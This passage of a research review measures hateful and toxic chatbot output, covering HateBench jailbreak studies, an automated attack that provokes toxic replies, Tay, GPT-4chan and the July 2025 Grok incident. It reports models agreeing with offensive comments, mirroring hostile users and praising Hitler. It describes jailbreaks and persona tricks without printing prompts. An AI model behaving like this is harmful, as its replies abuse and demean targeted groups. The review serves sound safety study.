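Baheti and colleagues then tried to correct DialoGPT by training it further on safe replies that took no side. Human judges compared several models on 250 threads that ended with an offensive comment. The corrected model agreed with the comment 17.2% of the time, down from 21.2%, and its replies were offensive 18.4% of the time, down from 26.0%. Facebook's Blender, which had learned a friendly manner from polite conversations between paid workers, wrote the fewest offensive replies (13.6%) but agreed with the offensive comments most often (26.0%).

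In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) looked at how chatbots answer both harmless and toxic posts. They sent a million comments from 4chan's politics board and a million from Reddit to two chatbots, a small version of Blender and a bot trained on Twitter conversations. They counted a text as toxic if its Perspective score was 0.5 or more.

The reported figures imply that the small Blender gave toxic replies to 11% of toxic 4chan posts and 7% of harmless ones. For the Twitter bot, the rates were 15% and 4%. Harmless posts were much more common, so they led to 62% of the small Blender's toxic replies. Reddit posts led to toxic replies less often, between 1% and 4% of the time overall, depending on the bot and the forum.

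"Harmless" here only means that Perspective gave the post a low score. Many of the posts that set off toxic replies mentioned race, gender or politics, and on that board some were probably politely worded bigotry. Perspective was also unreliable. When three members of the team labelled 950 posts and replies, they judged only 53% of the texts Perspective had flagged to be toxic, and they found that it had missed 36% of the toxic ones. It flagged a mild remark about someone looking silly but not a calmly worded sentence that demeaned Black people.

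Si and colleagues also built an automated attack that uses harmless-looking questions to provoke toxic replies from chatbots. They tested it on three chatbots that they had not used to build it. The strongest version for each chatbot drew toxic replies to 4%, 10.6% and 10.7% of its questions. Ordinary polite conversation drew toxic replies less than 1% of the time.

Of the three defences tested, a filter that blocks unsafe messages worked best. It cut toxic replies to less than 4% on every chatbot, but left users without proper answers to harmless messages. Replacing the largest chatbot with a smaller copy trained to imitate it reduced the rate of toxic replies from 10.6% to 4.0% in one version of the attack. Further training on conversations in which speakers recover well from an uncivil remark reduced it from 9.9% to 5.7% in another. These two defences kept the chatbots useful but stopped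 only part of the attack.

### HateBench and its repetition

The chatbots in these early studies had little of the safety training that is now standard. Two later experiments with almost the same design give some idea of what has changed.

Shen and colleagues used six models to generate hate speech for HateBench, their test of hate speech detectors. They applied six simple requests, three negative and three positive or neutral, to each of 34 identity groups. They gave every resulting request to each model three times without a jailbreak and three times with each of two jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get round a model's safety training. This produced 1,836 outputs per model and 11,016 in all. Two of the researchers labelled each output as hateful, not hateful or a refusal, and a third settled disagreements. The labellers agreed well, with an alpha of 0.85.

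Of the outputs, 3,641 were judged hateful, 4,197 were judged not hateful and 3,178 were refusals. Without a jailbreak, the models produced hateful text in 340 of 3,672 outputs, or 9%. With a jailbreak, the rate was 45%. Half of the requests were not negative, so the 9% understates how often a negative request produced hateful text without a jailbreak. If all 340 hateful outputs came from negative requests, the rate for those requests was 19%.

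Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, using the same six models plus OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The nine models produced 16,524 outputs, of which 5,054 were hateful. The share of hateful outputs was 13% without a jailbreak and 39% with one.

| Model | Hateful outputs out of 1,836, Shen and colleagues | Hateful outputs out of 1,836, Becker and colleagues |
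|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | not tested | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 |

(Becker and colleagues print GPT-4's earlier count as 312, but only 321 fits the original total.)

OpenAI's models improved greatly. Mistral's model, though newer than most of the others, did worst, writing hateful text in 68% of its outputs. Newer models are therefore not always safer, and much depends on the developer. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, produced no hateful outputs, so whether a model is open or closed does not fully explain the difference. However, neither experiment tested altered versions of open-weight models.

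The four models in the middle of the table, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, are open-weight, and Becker and colleagues ran the same versions as Shen and colleagues. Yet the models' combined count of hateful outputs rose 49%, from 2,241 to 3,346, and their refusals fell from 2,054 to 344. Chance could hardly produce such large differences, so the two teams must have prompted the models or labelled the outputs differently. Shen and colleagues did not publish the outputs they had labelled as refusals, so Becker and colleagues could not find the cause.

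### A language model as the labeller

Labelling is one likely cause. Becker and colleagues could not label 16,524 texts by hand, so they gave another language model, GPT-5-mini, a set of instructions and asked it to assign each text one of the same three labels. When it answered with anything else, one of the researchers labelled the text.

To check the results, they labelled 100 outputs from each of the nine models by hand. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human label on 788 of the 900, or 87.6%. Most of its mistakes overstated the amount of hate, with 58 harmless texts labelled hateful and 19 hateful ones missed. Its precision for hate was 0.785 and its recall 0.919, so its counts should be about 17% too high (0.919 / 0.785 ≈ 1.17). Correcting for this would reduce the total from 5,054 to about 4,300. The error rate varied by model. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human label on 36% of OPT's texts,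 which were often incoherent, mostly because it labelled texts hateful that people did not. This may explain much of OPT's rise.

Becker and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini on the original HateBench texts, where it matched 86.4% of the human labels. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians but about 0.75 for texts about Asian people, so comparisons between target groups are less reliable than the totals.

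The zeros are more reliable, because GPT-5-mini made no mistakes on the samples from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, and its only mistake on those from GPT-4 was to label some refusals as harmless answers. GPT-3.5's fall of 58% is also convincing, because the counts for the unchanged models rose.

### How far the lower counts reach

The fall in OpenAI's counts is weaker evidence of general safety than it looks, because both jailbreaks had been public for years and a developer can train a model to resist a known jailbreak without making it resist new ones. One no longer worked on GPT-3.5, and neither worked on GPT-4. The improvement also may not be recent, since the names of the two model versions that Becker and colleagues used carry dates from early 2024.

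*RealToxicityPrompts*, a 2020 collection of sentence openings that was once a standard way to draw toxic text from a model, has also become less effective. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) reports that most of the prompts it tried from the collection never produced toxic text from current models, though some still did. Prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, were much more effective. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used them to stress-test four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and between 34% and 40% of their responses were toxic.

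The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. *TriEval* (2026) directly asked four models, including Mistral 7B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, for demeaning messages, such as one telling someone that they are worthless. All four refused every time. *TriEval* concludes that such refusals are a standard result of safety training, whatever the model's size or licence.

The figures for Mistral do not support such a broad conclusion. Becker and colleagues recorded only six refusals from Mistral-7B-Instruct in 1,836 attempts, 306 of which were negative requests with no jailbreak. The two tests may have used different versions of the model. Their requests also differed. One asked for an insult to a person and the other for statements about a group, and a model can learn to refuse the first without refusing the second. Three tests published in 2026, including the one from Zhang and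 colleagues, put the rate of toxic or hateful text from Mistral's instruction-tuned 7B models at 0%, 68% and 79%. Such rates depend on the test as well as the model.

Another limit is that, apart from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Becker and colleagues tested only small models, including GPT-5-nano, the smallest of its family. Their results cannot be generalized to the largest commercial models, which were trained differently.

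Above all, none of the 16,524 outputs was a reply to a post. A request for text about a named group states its subject, which should help a model recognise it, whereas a hateful reply might not name the group because the post it answers already has.

### Replies to real posts

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, studied a situation closer to that of a bot answering strangers. They had six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, the largest with 671 billion parameters, reply to the same posts that 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US election on X had answered. They gave the model only the person's political leaning in one condition, and the person's profile and 30 of their tweets in the other. They did not ask for abuse or use a jailbreak.

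Perspective scored about 5% of the human replies above 0.6 for toxicity. When the models were given only the user's political leaning, few of their replies were toxic. With the 30 tweets, all the models produced toxic replies more often, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 exceeded the human rate. The replies also became more partisan. DeepSeek's replies on behalf of Republican users matched their politics about 45% of the time when it was given only their leaning, and 95% of the time with the tweets.

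Nudo and colleagues then checked whether the models copied a person's rudeness or exaggerated it. For a reply with toxicity t, they calculated the share of the person's 30 tweets that were no more toxic:

P(t) = (number of tweets with toxicity ≤ t) / 30

A reply at least as toxic as 24 of the tweets scores 0.8. If a model copied the person's usual manner, its scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Nearly all the models' scores were skewed towards the upper half, and many of the replies from Google's models were at least as toxic as the person's most toxic tweet. The models exaggerated the most striking features of the tweets, including their toxicity, emojis and partisan hashtags.

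This is the best evidence here that an ordinary set-up can lead a model to write abusive replies that it would refuse to write if asked directly. But it covers only one country's election and a single reply to each post, and it measures toxicity, which can include angry remarks about a candidate that are not hate speech. *@GrokSet* (2026) found the same pattern outside the laboratory, where Grok's public replies on X generally withstood direct abuse but could mirror a hostile user's tone.

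Generated replies may not pass for human ones, even when they are toxic. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models answer posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. A classifier could tell the machine replies from human ones at least 85% of the time at first, and 70% to 80% of the time after the team tuned the models to sound more human. Toxicity scores were among the most useful clues on all three platforms. The replies also differed in content from what the real users wrote, with a median cosine similarity of about 0.2 to 0.3.

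Base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were also the most toxic, so the safety training that an operator would want to avoid makes replies easier to recognise as machine-generated. These detection results come from classifiers, however, and Pagan and colleagues note that human readers often miss the clues that classifiers use.

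### The same questions in Persian and English

Almost all of these experiments were in English, but the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots' answers in two languages. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) covers March 2026 tests of GPT-5, Gemini 3-Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, all recent models at the time. ADL (2026) announced the results on 8 July.

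The researchers wrote eight questions about the war with Iran that someone who had encountered conspiracy theories might ask. Some contained an antisemitic assumption or a derogatory term. They put each question to each model ten times in both languages and checked whether the answer named the antisemitism and rejected it. They did not ask the models to write hate, so their results are more comparable to ToxiChat's findings on agreement than to HateBench's counts.

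Every model named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. One question suggested that Jews controlled the American president. Grok's English answers said firmly that there was no credible evidence for this, whereas one of its Persian answers denied it only "in the strictest sense". Another question used an adjective that turns Jewishness into an insult. Gemini's English answers identified it as antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and strategy. The Persian answers were also shorter and less up to date, and some treated a war that had already begun as a future possibility. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones.

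ADL describes these differences with examples and general statements but gives no rate for each model. The stated design would give 640 answers (8 × 10 × 4 × 2), but ADL counts 800 and does not explain the difference. The researchers analysed the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker reviewed a random sample of 20. The translation could therefore account for some of the softer wording, but not for missing links or outdated facts.

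In an earlier, larger test, the ADL held more than 25,000 chats with six leading models between August and October 2025 and found gaps in how all six responded to antisemitic and extremist material, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) reports that Grok did worst.

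The ADL attributes the difference between the languages to training data. English has far more news, scholarship and advocacy that identifies antisemitic ideas and explains what is wrong with them. The insulting adjective is common in everyday Persian, so it appears often in the training data, seldom with any objection. Native speakers who rate answers during training may overlook it because it is so familiar. The ADL did not test this explanation, but it fits the way language models learn, and it would apply to any language in which people repeat a prejudice more often than they challenge it in writing.

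## What deployed systems have done

The ADL's researchers wrote their own questions, but anyone can question a chatbot on a public platform, and some people want it to misbehave. Evidence of how chatbots respond to the public comes from reported incidents, which don't show how often hateful replies occur, and from large samples of ordinary conversations. Those samples give a rate but may miss the replies that made the news.

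### Tay, GPT-4chan and the GPT Store

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young American adults, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon found they could make it repeat whatever they typed, and it also began to produce racist, antisemitic and misogynistic replies of its own. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 90,000 tweets, and deleted the worst of them. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised in a company blog post. He blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users who had exploited a weakness Microsoft had overlooked, but he did not describe the weakness.

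The tweets in which Tay repeated users' words are a marginal case of machine-made hate, since Tay did not compose them. They still reached other users under Microsoft's name.

GPT-4chan wrote hateful posts without being provoked. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, built it in 2022 by further training GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board. Kilcher then let bots running the model post on the same board, where they wrote about a tenth of one day's posts. Some regulars grew suspicious, partly because one very busy poster always appeared to be in the Seychelles. The bots kept posting until Kilcher stopped them. Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, later disabled downloads, but this did not affect copies people already had.

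GPT-4chan shows that one person with modest means can generate a large share of a forum's posts. It is weaker evidence about other platforms, because 4chan requires no account to post and abuse is so common on the board GPT-4chan used that another hateful post hardly stands out.

The custom chatbots that Shen and colleagues found in OpenAI's GPT Store took less skill to make, because their makers could set them up with instructions in ordinary language. Their presence in the store shows that some passed OpenAI's checks. It is unknown how many people used them or whether anyone posted their output as replies, because the conversations are private.

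### Grok in July 2025

Grok is the closest thing yet to a mass-market system for generating replies. Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag its account under a post and get a public answer in the thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 of these requests and their answers from the first three months. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, so Grok usually joins a conversation that other people have started.

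On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", according to CBS News. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds into Grok's replies. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

Over the following day, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget reports that some of these posts were unprompted. The update was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. According to PolitiFact's timeline, Grok's account began to disown the earlier posts at around that time. xAI deleted many of the hateful replies but did not say how many there had been. It announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" and paused Grok's replies that evening.

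Three explanations followed. The first, posted from Grok's account, was "an earlier model iteration". Grok probably generated that post like any other, so it is not evidence of the cause. The next day Musk blamed Grok's eagerness to please its users. Late on 11 July xAI published a fuller explanation, and Willison (2025) reproduces its central passage.

By this account, the update had restored old instructions. xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions to see what changed (tests known as ablations) and traced the replies to three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand and reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

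xAI concluded that these lines sometimes led Grok to ignore its "core values" for the sake of an engaging answer. They also made it reinforce any hate speech already in the thread, because it put matching the earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

xAI blamed instructions that let users' posts steer the replies, so the incident was a failure of context as well as of generation. Safety training is supposed to keep a model from answering a hostile thread with hostility, but the developer's own instructions worked against this. Nudo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave models a user's past tweets.

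The posts that xAI blames were in the same thread, and the passage does not mention a search, so this was not clearly a failure of retrieval. Unlike the passages in the RAG experiments, the harmful text was already part of the conversation, so removing hateful posts from a search index would not have kept it from Grok.

xAI's account also leaves some of the replies unexplained. If Grok brought up Nazism without any prompting, the thread cannot have been the whole cause, and the instruction to be blunt is a likelier one. The dates are a problem too. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* has the antisemitic posts coming to light at the weekend, before the update of Monday night. If that is right, the update did not cause all of them, and the changes that xAI had made on purpose in the preceding days deserve more suspicion than its explanation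 gives them.

Nobody outside xAI can repeat the company's tests. xAI has removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions, so outsiders can at least read those.

In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is’* (2025), the Stanford law professor Nate Persily said the bigger question was whether mass prodding by users or flawed instructions had produced Grok's replies. The evidence favours the instructions as the cause. Users had been provoking chatbots in public since Tay, so a developer could expect hostile threads, and only xAI could decide how Grok should respond to them.

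Some reports merge this incident with an earlier one. Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025) dates Grok's posts doubting the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust to 8 July, but PolitiFact lists posts of this kind under May. If the May date is correct, the posts were a separate failure that the July update cannot explain.

### Turkey

On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court, Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, blocked about 50 of Grok's posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). The authorities objected to insults against President Erdoğan, Atatürk (the founder of modern Turkey) and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Prosecutors in Ankara also opened an investigation. X removed some of the posts and hid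 others from users in Turkey, as Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports.

In September 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, citing national security and public order. X did not comply at the time, and the order was still not in force by August 2026, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026).

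The 12 posts in that title are separate from the 50. Turkish courts blocked them in four cases between February 2025 and August 2026. The posts concerned alleged favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation, an irregular academic appointment and fake diplomas. Such allegations are not hate speech, and insults to a president or to articles of faith are not hate speech under the United Nations' working definition. The number of posts Turkey has blocked therefore does not measure how much hate Grok produces.

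### Poland, the European Commission and France

Poland's complaint about Grok covered both political insults and antisemitism. Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025) describes remarks about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The most prominent remark came after a user asked Grok to describe a political situation in the style of a gangster film, according to Notes from Poland (2025). The reply was obscene and included sexist abuse of Tusk's wife.

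On 9 July the Polish digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. Agence Europe reports that he cited the antisemitic posts and asked for an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms.

The Commission confirmed the next day that it was in touch with X. On 19 September 2025 it sent X formal questions about Grok, some of them about the antisemitic replies, according to a Commission press release reprinted by IT-Online. It opened a formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026 but gave a different reason. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives manipulated sexual images as its example of illegal content and does not mention the replies of July 2025. The investigation covers the spread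 of illegal content in general, so it could still include hateful text.

The Commission had not decided the case as of 3 December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle also notes that X has published three annual reports on the risks of its services, none of which assessed Grok. Because the law leaves platforms to assess their own risks, a company can leave out its most troublesome feature by treating it as a separate product.

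The Commission has fined X once under the same law, imposing a penalty of 120 million euros in December 2025 over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. The deceptive design was X's blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X has challenged the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge. No European penalty so far concerns anything that Grok wrote.

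French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of X in July 2025 over possible manipulation of its algorithm. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*, they extended it in November 2025 to an allegation that Grok had generated statements denying the Holocaust, and in January 2026 to sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors later searched X's offices and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino (Sutherland, 2026, *French Prosecutors Raid X Offices and Summon Musk*).

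### Later trouble over images

Most of the official action over Grok in 2026 has concerned images. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people to undress or sexualise them. Vergnolle puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over such images on 23 November 2026 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary named in the suits alongside X, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and that the people misusing the tool were to blame.

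These images are a form of abuse, often directed at women, but they are not hateful replies in text. They are relevant here mainly because they bear on the operator's general approach to safety. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, the year of the antisemitic replies.

### A million tweets around Grok

*@GrokSet*, a dataset of Grok's conversations on X, suggests that Grok is rarely abusive, despite the public record of its worst moments. The dataset contains 1,098,394 tweets in 182,707 threads, collected from March to early October 2025. Detoxify, a free classifier that scores toxicity and several narrower categories from 0 to 1, flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic. That was 0.09% of its replies, which implies a total of about 400,000. Even this low rate can produce many toxic replies on a large platform, at about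 900 per million.

Of the flagged replies, Detoxify labelled 150 obscene, 117 toxic in a general sense, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit. It labelled none as a threat or an identity attack, the category closest to hate speech.

The count of zero identity attacks could have missed hateful replies because of how the program assigned labels. A reply first needed a general toxicity score above 0.9. The program then checked narrower categories in a fixed order (severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack) and assigned the first one that fitted. It would therefore label an obscene attack on a religious group as obscenity, and an insulting one as an insult. Calmly worded bigotry would probably not score above 0.9, so the program would not count it.

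Three people then read all 366 flagged replies and found almost no severe violations, so it is unlikely that many identity attacks were mislabelled. Because they read only flagged replies, they could not have found hateful ones that Detoxify missed.

The method also left out some languages. The researchers used one version of Detoxify for English and another for Spanish, Russian, French, Italian, Turkish and Portuguese. Neither covered Polish, so the method was poorly suited to catching the abuse of Polish politicians. This gap may matter a good deal, since Bobek and colleagues found that most requests to Grok were in languages other than English.

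### Personas and borrowed tone

The three readers also looked at what came before each toxic reply. Grok rarely became toxic unprompted, and they found no case of it complying with a direct request for something dangerous. The toxic replies mostly came in two kinds of conversation, neither of which involved an elaborate jailbreak. In one, a user asked Grok to play a character, and it treated the character's foul language as part of the role. In the other, a user was hostile or swore, and Grok answered in the same style.

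The examples are milder than the word "toxic" suggests. In one, Grok translated a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal into the style of a rapper, with added swearing, as a user had asked. In another, a user addressed Grok with a slur, and it gave a correct scientific explanation full of obscenities. Neither reply attacks a group. The gangster-film reply about Tusk was the same kind of failure, but the result was worse because it included abuse of real people in the adopted style.

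Because the readers examined only toxic replies, their finding does not show how often asking for a persona produces one. Thousands of other users may have asked for a character and received a harmless answer. Estimating the risk would require collecting all the requests for a persona and counting how many received toxic replies. The paper also does not give separate totals for personas and borrowed tone.

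Grok also resisted some attempts to elicit hateful replies. When one user asked how a cartoon character would deal with an antisemitic conspiracy, Grok answered about the character but rejected the conspiracy as out of place in the story. When users were just trying to provoke it, Grok usually made a joke and changed the subject.

Chatbots other than Grok also mirror their users' toxicity. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from links that users had made public. They averaged the toxicity of the user's messages and of the chatbot's replies in each conversation. The rank correlation between the two averages, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical orderings, was between 0.45 and 0.66 for every chatbot.

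Imitation is only one possible cause of that correlation. A user who pastes in an abusive message and asks for a translation will get abusive text back. A conversation about a violent film may also raise both scores without hostility on either side.

### Why the rates differ so much

Yan and colleagues also measured how often each chatbot's replies were toxic, using Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service.

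| Chatbot | Conversations | Replies flagged by Detoxify | Replies flagged by OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 946 | 6.4% | 3.1% |

Using Detoxify, Yan and colleagues found a toxicity rate for Grok about 40 times the one in *@GrokSet*, although both studies used the same family of classifiers. The main reason is probably the threshold. Yan and colleagues counted a reply as toxic if it scored above 0.1, whereas *@GrokSet* generally required 0.9. The conversations also differ. Grok's public answers on X are short, while the replies in the shared chats average more than 1,100 tokens, so each has more chances to include a word that triggers the classifier.

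The comparison between chatbots is unreliable too. Claude has the highest rate by one detector and a middling rate by the other, and its figures come from fewer than a thousand conversations. Grok ranks first or second by both, which is fairly good evidence that it is more toxic than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. But none of these percentages is a rate of hate speech. OpenAI's service also flags sexual and violent content, and people may share conversations because the chatbot produced something outrageous.

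Bobek and colleagues used a language model to sort requests to Grok by purpose. More than half asked for information or a fact-check, and only 0.4%, or about 680, counted as harassment. That category includes insults aimed at Grok itself and requests to make someone look ridiculous in a picture, so hateful requests must be rarer still, unless some were among the 9.9% labelled as humour. The model was only moderately accurate, and its errors matter most for a category this small. Still, hostile users appear to be a tiny minority of those who tag Grok, and the incidents of July 2025 did not require many of them.

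### How far the replies travel

A hateful reply does more damage if it starts a long quarrel. Grok's posts generally start fewer than people's do. In *@GrokSet*, its posts received an average of 2.55 replies, compared with 4.48 for people's posts in the dataset. (Both averages leave out the post that began each thread, which usually gets far more attention than the rest.) A busy thread brings more replies to everyone in it, so the researchers also compared posts within the same thread, using the model

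log(replies + 1) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if Grok wrote the post, 0 if a person did) + a term for the thread + random error.

They estimated β₁ at −0.470. Since e^(−0.470) ≈ 0.625, they report that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies. But that percentage applies to the number of replies plus one, so replies themselves fall by more when there are few of them. If a person's post would get one reply, the sum falls from 2 to 1.25, leaving 0.25 of a reply, a drop of 75%. If it would get nine, the drop is about 42%. Likes fell much less, by 8.3% on the same measure.

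The researchers suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity discourage people from answering. If so, the result may not hold for hateful replies, which are not neutral. Grok's posts also received slightly more quotations than people's did (0.68 per post against 0.55, with overlapping margins of error), and a quotation can show a reply to people who never saw the thread. These averages cover hundreds of thousands of mostly harmless answers, so they are a poor guide to how far an outrageous one will spread.

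### Deleted posts and short bursts

Deletion makes all these rates too low. Operators remove hateful replies much more often than harmless ones, and a researcher who collects posts later finds only what is left. Suppose that the true share of hateful replies is r, that X deletes a share D of them before the researchers arrive, and that it deletes a share d of the other replies. When hateful replies are rare, the share that researchers observe is approximately

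r × (1 − D) / (1 − d).

The researchers treat the 0.09% rate of toxic replies in *@GrokSet* as a lower bound. They recovered every message in only 89.7% of the threads, and a deleted Grok reply could not have appeared in the search they used to find threads. X has not published its deletion rates. As a hypothetical example, if it had deleted 80% of the toxic replies and 5% of the others, the true rate would be about 0.43%. Bobek and colleagues also had to exclude exchanges in which the request or the answer had disappeared.

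Deletion also leaves the record of incidents incomplete. People take screenshots of replies that shock them, but a hateful reply deep in a quiet thread may be deleted before anyone notices it. The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum, as is the number of hateful replies recorded in each.

Even without deletion, a sample spread over seven months would include few conversations from an event as short as the one in July 2025. The million-tweet dataset drew a fixed number of conversations from every six-hour period, usually up to 300 but only about 150 in July. At that rate, the 16 hours of the faulty update would contribute around 400 conversations, or 0.2% of the total. The quota stayed the same however busy Grok was, so a rush of users trying to provoke it would not have increased that period's share of the sample. Grok's low average rate of toxic replies is therefore compatible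 with a very high rate during those 16 hours.

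## What hateful replies do to people and conversations

Rates and incident counts measure how much abuse a system produces, but not how that abuse affects the people who receive it. Researchers have studied those effects by surveying people about harassment and by tracking how Twitter users behaved after someone insulted them. Nearly all of this work is about abuse that people wrote, or that the researchers assumed people wrote.

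### How many people report harassment

Pew Research Center's latest full survey of online harassment questioned more than 10,000 American adults in September 2020, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. In *The State of Online Harassment*, the center reports that 41% had experienced at least one of six kinds of harassment. The mildest kinds were the most common, as 31% said someone had called them an offensive name and 26% said someone had tried to embarrass them on purpose. A quarter had experienced at least one severe kind, meaning physical threats (14%), stalking, sexual harassment or sustained harassment (11% each). The overall figure was the same as in 2017, but the share reporting severe harassment had risen from 18% to 25%.

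Much of this harassment was not hate speech. People could give more than one reason for being harassed, and half of those who had been harassed cited their political views, a third their gender, 29% their race or ethnicity and 19% their religion. Some groups were much more likely than others to attribute the harassment to their identity. Among those who had been harassed, 54% of Black adults cited their race or ethnicity, compared with 17% of White adults.

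The Anti-Defamation League's figures are newer and higher. Its *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024) found that 56% of American adults had experienced harassment at some point and 41% had experienced a severe form. In the previous 12 months, 22% of adults had experienced severe harassment, up from 18% a year earlier, and the rate among transgender respondents was 45%. Half of teenagers aged 13 to 17 reported some harassment in the past year.

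ADL (2024) describes the 56% as part of an upward trend, but the earlier jump is suspiciously large. ADL (2023) put the share of people who had ever experienced harassment at 52%, up from 40% the year before. If that were accurate, a fifth of the people who had never been harassed (12 of every 60) would have been harassed for the first time within a year. That is possible, but some of the rise probably came from who answered the survey or how they understood the questions.

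Survey wording makes a large difference to the results. Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) reports that 27% of 10,000 American women had experienced online harassment, well below the 38% of women in Pew's older survey. Incogni sells a privacy service, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The report's definition of abuse includes AI-generated harassment, but the 27% combines this with cyberbullying, sexual harassment and the publication of private details.

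Bystanders see hateful replies too. Eurostat's *54% of young people encountered hostile messages online* (2026) covers messages hostile or degrading towards groups or individuals, whoever the target was. In 2025, 54.0% of internet users aged 25 to 34 in the European Union came across such messages, compared with 28.1% of those aged 65 to 74. Among users aged 16 to 24, 57.2% of women and 50.4% of men did.

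Some people respond to hate by hiding who they are. In the ADL's 2024 survey, 41% of Jewish adults said they had changed their behaviour online to avoid being recognised as Jewish. In AP-NORC's *Most Jewish Americans think antisemitism is a serious problem* (2026), about half that share, roughly 2 in 10, said they had been harassed over their faith in the past year, either online or verbally. The surveys are two years apart, and fear of violence offline must explain some of the caution, but hate probably also silences people who have never received a hateful reply.

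The number of people who leave a site is a poor measure of harm because people leave for many reasons. Gottfried (2026), in *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*, found that the most common reason was loss of interest. Sidoti (2026), in *LGBTQ Americans Stand Out for Being Part of Online Communities*, notes that some LGBTQ adults leave because people are being harassed.

### Toxic conversations on Twitter

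Surveys depend on people's memories and on what they count as harassment. Twitter data avoids both problems, but it covers only what people did on Twitter.

In their 2022 study, Salehabadi and colleagues defined a conversation as a tweet and only its direct replies. Of their 85,389 conversations, 23% contained at least one toxic tweet. These conversations averaged 5.19 tweets, compared with 2.37 for the others. The difference was still about 2.7 tweets after the team adjusted for the characteristics of the accounts involved.

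It would be easy to conclude that abuse prolongs a conversation. But a long conversation also has more chances to include a toxic tweet. About 11% of all the tweets were toxic. If they were scattered at random, the probability of finding at least one in a conversation of n tweets would be

1 − (1 − 0.11)ⁿ

which is 21% for two tweets, 44% for five and 69% for ten. Toxic conversations would therefore be longer on average even if nobody reacted to toxicity at all. Salehabadi and colleagues mention this possibility themselves.

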